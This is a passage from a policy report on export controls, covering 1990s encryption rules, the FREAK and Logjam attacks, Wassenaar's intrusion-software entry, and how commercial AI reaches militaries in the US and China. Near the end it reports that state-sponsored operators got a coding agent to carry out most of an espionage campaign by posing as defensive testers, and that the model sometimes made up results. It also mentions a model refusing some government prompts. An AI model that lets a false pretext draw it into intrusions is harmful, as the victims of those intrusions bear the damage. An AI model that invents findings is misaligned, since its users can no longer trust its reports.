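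The bigger gap in the argument is that it overlooks general-purpose software. A 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA found no such software with encryption from any foreign maker. Careful buyers could get a strong cipher from Switzerland, but most people did not shop for encryption. They used whatever security came with their browser or word processor, and those programs were mostly American, supplied by companies such as Microsoft and Netscape.

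Estimates of the cost to American firms came mainly from the firms' own associations:

- The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association that put known losses in 1993 at $160 million.
- The Business Software Alliance said in 1993 that $6–9 billion of company revenue was at risk.
- The Computer Systems Policy Project, another industry group, estimated that in 2000 firms would have $3–6 billion of encryption sales at risk, and $30–60 billion of sales of the computer systems that went with them.

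The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year. The market was hard to measure partly because a lost sale leaves no record when a foreign customer never invites an American firm to bid. It was also hard to decide how much of a product's price to count when encryption is a small but essential feature.

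The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American browsers. By 1998 it had half the European market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so the export controls had given a foreign competitor a way into a much larger business.

### The rule of January 2000

In May 1996, the National Research Council's committee recommended gradually relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and allowing exports of DES. It also wanted more research funding and penalties for using encryption in crimes, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). That December, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so most of this encryption was no longer legally a munition. In 1998,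 the administration dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on common encryption limits.

The decisive change came on 14 January 2000, when new rules let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. An exporter with a popular product could now expect to be allowed to sell it abroad. Anyone could also post encryption source code on the internet for free use, provided they notified the government. Lawyers still objected to much in the rules, and FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* describes long and convoluted definitions of terms as simple as "publicly available".

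### What the delay was worth

The encryption controls are usually considered a failure, and they did fail to deny other countries encryption. PGP was abroad almost at once, and major powers designed their own ciphers and never needed American ones. But officials had said that their aim was to delay the spread of encryption, and the evidence on delay is more favourable. The National Research Council, which wanted looser rules, still found that the controls had done a good deal to slow the use of encryption worldwide. American products dominated the market, and foreign firms had not filled the gap.

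The delay also affected Americans. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in shops but limited the downloadable version to 40 bits, and most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module to all customers. The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States, where no law restricted them.

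It is harder to say how much of the delay came from the controls. The committee pointed out that few people used encryption in the United States either, perhaps because they did not worry much about security. Even after strong encryption became legal to export in 2000, encrypted pages did not make up half of the pages Firefox users loaded until about 2017. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market products by several years, and its everyday use by less. Only people with access to secret records could say what intelligence the NSA gained in that time.

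The controls did best at keeping officials informed. Companies had to describe their products to the government throughout the 1990s, and the technical review continued after 2000. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Commerce still argued that the controls could be very effective, because a core group of firms supplied much of the world's cryptography and most of the new foreign makers were in friendly countries.

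### FREAK and Logjam

The export policy caused harm that outlasted it. One multinational told the National Research Council about a break-in at its office in China, where intruders apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site. That kind of harm should have ended with the policy in 2000.

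The remaining harm was in how browsers and websites agree on a cipher. At the start of a connection, the browser lists the methods it supports and the website picks one. In the 1990s, websites had to support weak "export" methods or lose their foreign visitors. The 1992 deal had limited message keys to 40 bits and the public keys used to agree on them to 512 bits. Public keys must be much longer than message keys to be equally strong, because attackers have better ways to break them than trying every value. After 2000 nobody needed the export methods, but many programmers and website operators never removed them.

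In March 2015 researchers announced an attack they called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network could alter the browser's opening message so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The website would reply with a 512-bit RSA key, and a bug made several major browsers accept it even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break such a key in under eight hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many websites used the same key for long periods, so breaking one key could expose many visitors. More than a third of websites with valid security certificates still accepted the export methods. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

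Logjam followed in May and used the same trick against Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a key. It worked on 8.4% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable sites used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculations for that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

Browser bugs and lazy maintenance were partly to blame for both flaws. But the weak encryption methods existed only because the government had required them, and they still endangered Americans and foreigners 15 years after it reversed its policy.

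### From ciphers to model weights

Encryption software was as easy to copy as model weights are. The National Research Council warned in 1996 that a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit, and that a disk of encryption software looks like any other disk. Likewise, a licence rule can stop a company from releasing model weights, but it can do little once someone has posted them, as developers of open-weight models do deliberately.

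The speech cases apply less clearly to model weights. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because people read it, and they expressly left open the status of object code, the strings of 0s and 1s that a machine runs. Weights are closer to object code, since researchers can study them but nobody reads them to learn an idea the way a cryptographer reads Snuffle. *Junger* helps a company somewhat more, because the Sixth Circuit accepted that something functional can still be protected. Printing the weights to avoid export controls would be impractical. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and would fill 560 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

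The United States could not keep strong encryption to itself because cryptographers in other countries were designing it too. The strong ciphers IDEA and CAST-128 came from Switzerland and Canada, respectively. In October 2000 the US government chose a Belgian design to replace DES as its own standard. Frontier AI is also developed abroad, but in far fewer places than encryption was. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems.

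The main reason is cost. One programmer wrote the first PGP and a student wrote Snuffle, whereas the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A government therefore has only a few firms to watch as possible suppliers of a substitute for a frontier model. This makes Commerce's argument about a core group of firms stronger for AI than it was for encryption, although not all of these firms are in friendly countries.

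Running the model also takes hardware that PGP never needed. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 occupies 2.8 terabytes, so just loading it would fill the memory of 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. This is an obstacle for a small group, but it shrinks over time. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Smaller models already run on consumer computers. The need for hardware therefore limits access to the newest abilities most, and limits access to any particular ability only for a time.

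Delay may also be worth more for AI than for encryption, which would strengthen the case for controlling models. A sound 128-bit cipher that left the country in 1992 is still beyond any key search, so its owner never needed another. A stolen model keeps any dangerous abilities it has but soon falls behind the best models, so a rival who wants to keep up has to steal again or learn to build. But export controls can also weaken foreign defenders, as they did when foreign banks and offices had to make do with 40-bit keys. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence. A licence rule that keeps a model from foreign attackers also keeps it from foreign companies trying to find and fix their own flaws.

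## 1996–2026: the Wassenaar Arrangement and software that breaks into computers

A country that controls a technology alone may lose sales to foreign competitors, as American encryption firms complained throughout the 1990s. Governments therefore try to agree on what to control. Since 1996 a group of them has done so for conventional arms and many dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 its members began to control hacking tools under an entry on "intrusion software", which is the closest precedent for a control on AI models that can break into computers.

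### How the arrangement works

Wassenaar is a political commitment, not a treaty. Its members keep a munitions list and a dual-use list. Government specialists discuss changes in an Experts Group (NTI, *Wassenaar Arrangement*), and a plenary in Vienna normally adopts them each December if every member agrees. Each government then puts the new entries into its own law. Britain's consolidated control list marks entries that originated in Wassenaar with a W (UK government, 2025).

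Each Wassenaar member makes its own licensing decisions. If Germany refuses to license the sale of a particularly sensitive item to a buyer in Pakistan, it tells the other members. If Italy approves essentially the same sale within the next three years, it has to tell them too, but only after it has decided. Under CoCom, Italy would have needed every member's consent. Each Wassenaar member can still veto additions to the list of controlled items.

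The lists do not cover basic scientific research, or software and technology "in the public domain", meaning that people can pass it on without restriction. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. A future entry for AI model weights would therefore not cover weights that a company posts online, a gap the American rules also have, unless the entry overrode the public-domain exemption.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 members. They include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Russia, the Netherlands and most other European Union countries. China, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members. China is the only serious rival to the United States in frontier AI, Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Israel is home to several of the best-known spyware companies.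 Israel and Taiwan use the Wassenaar lists in their own controls but have no vote on their contents.

### The encryption limits of 1998

The lists originally exempted mass-market software and software in the public domain. Australia, France, New Zealand, Russia and the United States controlled such software anyway if it contained encryption, so an American company needed a licence to export a program that a German competitor could export freely. The Clinton administration wanted the other countries to control it too.

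In December 1998 it got part of what it wanted when members agreed to control most encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits. They left encryption with keys of up to 56 bits uncontrolled, five months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken a 56-bit key. Mass-market products could use keys of up to 64 bits without a licence. The public-domain exemption survived, so free programs such as PGP remained outside the common list.

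Members continued to follow different encryption policies despite the common limits. In June 1999 the German government announced that it would not restrict encryption at home and wanted German makers to compete better abroad. In January 2000 the United States lifted most of its export controls on retail encryption. Members dropped the 64-bit limit for mass-market products that December. The agreement had taken years of American lobbying but mattered for only about a year, partly because the American government changed its position.

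### What members meant by "intrusion software"

In the early 2010s, security researchers found that governments were using European spyware against their critics. The United Arab Emirates had targeted the activist Ahmed Mansoor with FinFisher, sold by Gamma International, and with spyware from the Italian company Hacking Team. *Looking the Other Way*, a report by Human Rights Watch (2026), recounts these cases and the campaign that followed. At the December 2013 plenary, the Arrangement's members added Britain's proposed entry for intrusion software and another for systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network.

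Under the definition, intrusion software is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or change data on it;
- change the normal course of a running program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Members controlled the equipment and software for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. With a product like Hacking Team's, a police force installs a hidden program on a suspect's phone and runs it from a server. The hidden program is the intrusion software, but the licence requirement applied to the server and the tools that build and deliver the program. This was practical, because otherwise a victim who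 carried an infected phone across a border would technically have been exporting a controlled item.

### The objection from security researchers

People who defend computers use many of the same techniques as people who attack them. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control of a program. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it. Some security products insert code into running programs and hide from malware that tries to switch them off.

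The control on technology caused the most trouble. A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a Japanese company's software might need to explain to its engineers how to build a working exploit. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and sending it to Japan would be an export. If the researcher had to wait weeks for a licence, customers would stay vulnerable. Publishing the details would need no licence, but criminals could read them before the company had fixed the flaw.

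The European Union applied the entry from the end of 2014. The United States took much longer. In May 2015 BIS proposed a rule that would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. Officials would have looked favourably on some exports, including those to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries and to the governments of close allies. By default, they would have refused licences for products that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. The rule would also have stopped companies from exporting some of these products under an existing exemption for encryption.

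BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Because of the deemed export rule, a company could need a licence for a conversation between two of its own engineers in California. In autumn 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications of moving exploits out of Japan, which had already adopted the entry. In March 2016 the American government said it would try to renegotiate the text.

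Members agreed on the main changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording from operating and communicating with intrusion software to its "command and control", which describes a spyware server more closely. They excluded software that only provides updates the device's owner has authorised. They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.

BIS published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows most sales to private customers in friendly countries without an application. The exception generally excludes government customers in countries such as China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and sets tighter limits on private customers in the most sensitive destinations. It also excludes any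 sale where the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's permission.

| Activity | Wassenaar text of 2013 | US proposal of 2015 | Wassenaar text of 2017 | US rule of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a spyware server to the Saudi police | Licence | Licence, probably refused | Licence | Licence |
| Telling a Japanese company how to exploit a flaw in its product | Licence, on a plain reading | Licence, on a plain reading | No licence | No licence |
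| Selling a commercial tool for testing break-ins to a German bank | Licence | Licence | Licence if the tool delivers or commands intrusion software | No application needed |
| Posting such a tool for anyone to download | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |

The researchers were largely right about the 2013 text, and the revision fixed its worst problems. But the code of a penetration testing tool does not show whether its user has permission to break in. BIS had to ask about the customer and the purpose instead. As a result, much of the American control now depends on what exporters know and whether they are honest about it.

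The revised text fits general-purpose AI models badly because the entry covers software "specially designed or modified" to create, deliver or command intrusion software. A model that can write exploits can usually also write a payroll system, and it was not specially designed for either. A version that a company had trained further for attacks might be covered. Members could delete the words "specially designed", but then the entry would also cover ordinary programming tools. Yet the ability is now too serious to ignore. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an Anthropic model that independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. This kind of ability reportedly prompted the American directive of June 2026. BIS avoided the problem of definition by naming two models.

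The 2017 exemption would also be less useful for AI than it was for researchers. It lets a company send a foreign software maker a description of a flaw, but not a controlled tool that the software maker could use to search for flaws.

### What happened to the spyware trade

Two of the companies that had prompted the entry ran into trouble with export law. Italy gave Hacking Team a global licence covering dozens of countries, then revoked it in the spring of 2016. After that, the company needed permission for each sale outside the EU. This should have hurt its business, but hackers had published its internal emails and source code the previous summer, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. A new owner took over the company in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, and it continued to make spyware.

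Germany was stricter, and its government reported that it had approved no exports of intrusion software after the EU rule took effect. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher companies with selling spyware to Turkish intelligence without a licence, under a contract worth about €5 million. By then the companies were insolvent and had closed. Germany's experience is probably the best evidence that the control can work, but enforcement took a criminal investigation, and prosecutors allege that the sale had already gone ahead.

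The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, which became the most notorious spyware product, with the approval of Israel's defence ministry. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List. The same month, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries where its firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. American pressure on NSO and the Israeli government may well have done more to restrict spyware sales than eight years of Wassenaar's common control list.

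The EU tried to fill some gaps in 2021 with a new regulation on dual-use exports. It requires a licence even for an unlisted surveillance product if the exporter knows, or the authorities say, that the customer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Under the regulation, governments should also consider the risk of such abuse when they decide on a licence.

EU governments still refuse few applications to export cyber-surveillance items. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on dual-use licensing counts 320 applications in 2024, to 71 destinations. Governments granted 293 licences and refused 13 that year, after granting 330 and refusing 20 the year before. Only 18 of the 320 applications were for intrusion software, while 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications.

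The approval rate of about 96% may understate how strict the controls are, because companies that expect a refusal might not apply. The small number of applications for intrusion software could mean that the rule deters exporters, that few European firms make such software, or that the business has moved elsewhere. The Commission publishes product types and destinations separately and gives only a total for approvals and refusals, so nobody outside government can tell from these figures which country bought which tool.

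Human Rights Watch sent freedom of information requests to all 27 EU member states, and seven provided documents. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters, refused or did not reply. The European Commission had said it reported the way it did to protect commercial confidentiality, since so few companies sell these products that detailed figures might identify them.

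The partial data are not encouraging. Bulgaria allowed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022, after researchers had documented how the authorities there spied on journalists and activists. Circles, an NSO affiliate, has a Bulgarian export licence until 2028, but the data do not connect it to the Azerbaijani sale. Poland licensed exports of interception systems to Rwanda in 2023, and its ministry told Human Rights Watch that it had identified no risk of human rights violations. The Polish case is evidence about the wider control system more than about the 2013 entry, because telecommunications interception systems have a separate entry.

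Whether export rules cover a product can depend on the words "specially designed". The Swedish company MSAB exports devices that get past a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's licensing authority explained that such products may fall outside the rules for cyber-surveillance items because their makers did not specially design them for covert surveillance. MSAB's customers in India can therefore buy a tool that opens a journalist's phone without the sale appearing in the EU's figures for cyber-surveillance exports. A company that sold a general AI model with strong hacking abilities could argue, with more justification, that it did not specially design the model for covert surveillance.

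### Russia's veto

Until 2022 Wassenaar's main weakness was that members applied the lists differently. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members have also struggled to add to the lists. Russia is still a member and can block any change. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, an alert from the law firm Hogan Lovells, Russia has used this power to stop updates to the dual-use list. Most other members now refuse to sell Russia advanced technology, so it has an interest in blocking new entries that could make such technology harder to buy elsewhere.

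Despite the deadlock, members agreed on some changes at the December 2025 plenary. They revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, parachutes, seabed surveying equipment and ceramic composites, and dropped controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair's statement lists no change concerning AI. South Korea took over the chair for 2026, and members planned to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary at their next plenary, in Vienna that December.

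Russia has blocked more important items. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a growing number of states adopting controls that members had discussed in Wassenaar but could not pass over the Russian veto. Members had often done much of the technical work on a proposal, so governments could put the draft entry into national law.

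### Parallel lists

The Netherlands and Japan limited exports of chipmaking tools on their own in 2023. France, Britain, Canada and the United States followed in 2024, each with controls on quantum computers. Their thresholds are very similar, starting at 34 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, with a limit on the error rate. The American rule of September 2024 also rewards countries that adopt equivalent controls by letting exporters send them many of the newly controlled items without a licence.

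EU states coordinate their national controls more than it appears, but the result is messier than a common list. Hogan Lovells counts seven member states with national lists, which may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Under EU law, one member state can require a licence for an item on another's list, and the Commission publishes a compilation of the lists for this purpose. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) summarises the entries of July 2026. Spain's list includes quantum computers and surveillance systems, the Dutch list concentrates on chipmaking equipment, and Finland's includes GPUs and TPUs, the kinds of chip that train and run AI models.

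The Commission wanted one European list instead, but it can amend the EU list by itself only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties, and Russia was blocking new ones in Wassenaar. Russia could not stop EU governments from making commitments of their own, so they agreed, "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items uniformly. The phrase comes from another European Commission report of July 2026, on the use of its power to amend the list.

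The Commission used this route in an update that took effect on 15 November 2025. It numbered the additional items in a new 500 series, so that quantum computers became 4A506. A second update followed on 20 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that it would add advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking. According to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters, the chips come under 3A501 and the equipment under 3B501.

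These entries bring the EU closer to the American approach of controlling the hardware behind AI. They cover chips and the machines that make them, and neither update added an entry for model weights like the American 4E091 of January 2025.

Parallel lists work best when the countries that adopt them make nearly all of the product. The Netherlands, Japan and the United States dominate the market for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, so they gain little from waiting for 42 states to agree. A smaller group can also include useful outsiders such as Taiwan, which cannot realistically join Wassenaar but belongs to the coalition of 39 governments that have imposed similar export restrictions on Russia. Such a group is much harder to build for AI models, because even if the United States persuaded its allies to add model weights to their control lists, buyers could still download a Chinese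 model.

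## 2017–2026: how commercial AI reaches armed forces

The same AI model can draft a bank's letters and an army's orders, so officials can't tell civilian from military use by examining the model. They have to find out who is using it and how that user got it. An armed force has five main ways to get a commercial model:

- sign a contract with the company that makes it;
- rent it through a cloud service or another company's platform;
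- download an open-weight model;
- buy a finished system from a civilian contractor that has built a model into it;
- use an ordinary subscription and hide who is behind the account.

American forces rely heavily on contracts and cloud services for commercial AI. American AI companies do not openly sell to the Chinese military, so the evidence about China mostly concerns downloads, contractors and hidden subscriptions.

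### Contracts and cloud services

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used commercial AI to analyse drone video. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after thousands of employees protested. Other companies took over the work.

Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up in 2023, identified more than 180 possible uses for language models, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025). The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. A court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) links that use to "various military operations".

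Much of the business went through other companies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this in unusual detail because Anthropic and the Pentagon had to set out the facts in a lawsuit. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through partners' platforms. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office made a direct two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Around the same time, it made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with the same ceiling.

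Anthropic knows little about what the Pentagon does with Claude. After it delivers the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it cannot read the prompts, change the model or switch it off. It can see more of what subscribers do on its commercial service, where automatic safeguards look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene.

Outsiders cannot always tell whether a military system contains a language model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, searched contract databases and defence news for American programmes from 2024 and 2025. Some descriptions did not name a model, so the author inferred from the system's functions that it probably contained one.

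### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception, an arrangement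 a commander would understandably object to.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws, one of which Congress had passed in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary.

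Because Hegseth had used two laws, the dispute went to two courts, and they disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the label applied under the 2010 law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and she doubted that officials feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth applied the label, Michael had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, and by April the government was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model.

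In September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

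The technical evidence partly supports both sides. In Judge Lin's court, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems. But a model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but there might not be time for that in a battle.

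On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so, and the label it had upheld was still in force.

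A supply chain risk designation may not keep a model out of military work altogether. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told Judge Lin the designation of Anthropic, which she later struck down, would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system.

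Export controls affected none of this, because they restrict what foreigners can get, not what a government does with its own companies' technology. The limits on American military use of Claude came from domestic law, military policy and Anthropic's contract terms. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman concludes from the Pentagon dispute and the June 2026 export order that the government, not companies, will decide which models and uses are too dangerous. That may be true of models that American companies keep under their control, but not of open-weight models.

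### Military-civil fusion in China

The Chinese government has tried for decades to connect its civilian and defence industries. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping made a central policy, aims to bring civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One of its main methods is to let private companies and civilian universities compete for military contracts. Suppliers can also get subsidies and a better reputation, which gives many of them commercial reasons to take part.

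The best public evidence on who supplies the PLA comes from its own contract notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. They work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

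- 243 of them, or 72%, were companies that did not report any state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms or research institutions did.
- State-owned firms and research institutions with defence ties still made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners by number of contracts.
- Civilian universities also won contracts with clear military uses. Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

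Some of these companies do more than supply components. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system.

The notices are a small and probably unrepresentative sample. They exclude classified contracts, and some from early 2023 are missing. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while the military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. "AI-related" included drones and data processing as well as language models. Some companies that reported no state ownership almost certainly had less obvious ties to the state. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning*, used 343 AI equipment contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records, but the two studies selected contracts differently,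 so the larger number in 2025 is not a measure of market growth.

### Llama, DeepSeek and Nvidia chips

Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, has been adapted for military use in both China and the United States. *Sovereign Large Language Models* describes ChatBIT, which Chinese developers adapted from Llama for gathering intelligence from public sources and for military communication. The American company Scale AI trained Defense Llama on material that included military doctrine and the laws of war, and offers it only on systems that the US government controls. Meta's terms banned military use, with a later exception for the United States and some allies, but Meta could not take back a copy from someone who ignored the terms. ChatBIT shows that developers could turn a downloaded model into a military tool, but not how widely the PLA uses it.

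By 2025 the PLA had good Chinese models to choose from. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records that year and found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated use of DeepSeek's models. Only one mentioned Qwen, from DeepSeek's larger rival Alibaba. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that claim or establish whether all the products in the records existed.

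Reuters also found 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100, a chip that the United States stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2022. The applications came from academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and at seven universities with a history of defence research. In the same two years these institutions filed 15 AI patents that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The applications don't show when anyone bought the A100s, so some may have arrived legally before the ban. Nvidia said that small numbers of old, second-hand chips raised no security concern and that China had plenty of its own chips for military work. Still, researchers at military institutions kept using American chips, which suggests that the chips made some difference. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, said in 2024 that American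 restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA, dated 2023 and 2024. Some were for advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and others were for suppliers to install DeepSeek's models. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests do not show which systems worked or which ones the PLA adopted. Other researchers cannot easily check the findings because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual documents.

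All this is strong evidence that the PLA wants commercial AI and has tried it in many roles, but it does little to show how much better the PLA fights as a result.

### Covert use of a subscription

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding agent, a version of Claude that can carry out tasks on a computer, to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got the model to do the work by falsely presenting it as defensive security testing.

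According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The model sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up results, so the operators had to check its work. The campaign was still the first publicly reported, largely autonomous cyber attack at scale outside a laboratory.

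The operators did not need a copy of Claude's weights or a shipment of chips. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 through its own monitoring. The company might never have found it if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

### What end-use rules can detect

Three American rules are meant to keep ordinary commercial items away from foreign armed forces. They cover different items:

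| Rule | When an exporter needs a licence | Items covered for China |
|---|---|---|
| Military end-use rule | The exporter knows that the item is for a military use or a military user | Items on a set list, including ordinary electronics, computers and aircraft parts |
| Military-intelligence rule | The exporter knows that the item is for military intelligence | Everything subject to the EAR |
| Entity List | A listed organisation is the buyer, the user or another party to the sale | Usually everything subject to the EAR |

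*The military end-use rule is shown as BIS widened it in 2020.*

"Knows" includes having good reason to suspect. Under the military end-use rule, a company also counts as a military user if its work is meant to support military uses. As written, the rule could cover many of the private suppliers that McFaul and colleagues found.

Exporters have to find out whether a customer has military contracts. The same customer might sell translation software to hospitals and to the PLA. Most of the suppliers in the CSET study were not under American restrictions, and many were young, so a list has to be updated often to catch them. Exporters could check Chinese procurement notices, but the PLA's requests for proposals have gone offline. BIS could list every organisation that wins a PLA contract, but that would also restrict much civilian trade and research.

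Even a correct listing can only make it harder for a Chinese company to buy American technology. It cannot stop the company from selling its own software to the PLA. BIS put the speech-recognition company iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, in 2021, but the new owners were ultimately iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital then won 20 of the contracts in the CSET study, more than any other company without reported state ownership.

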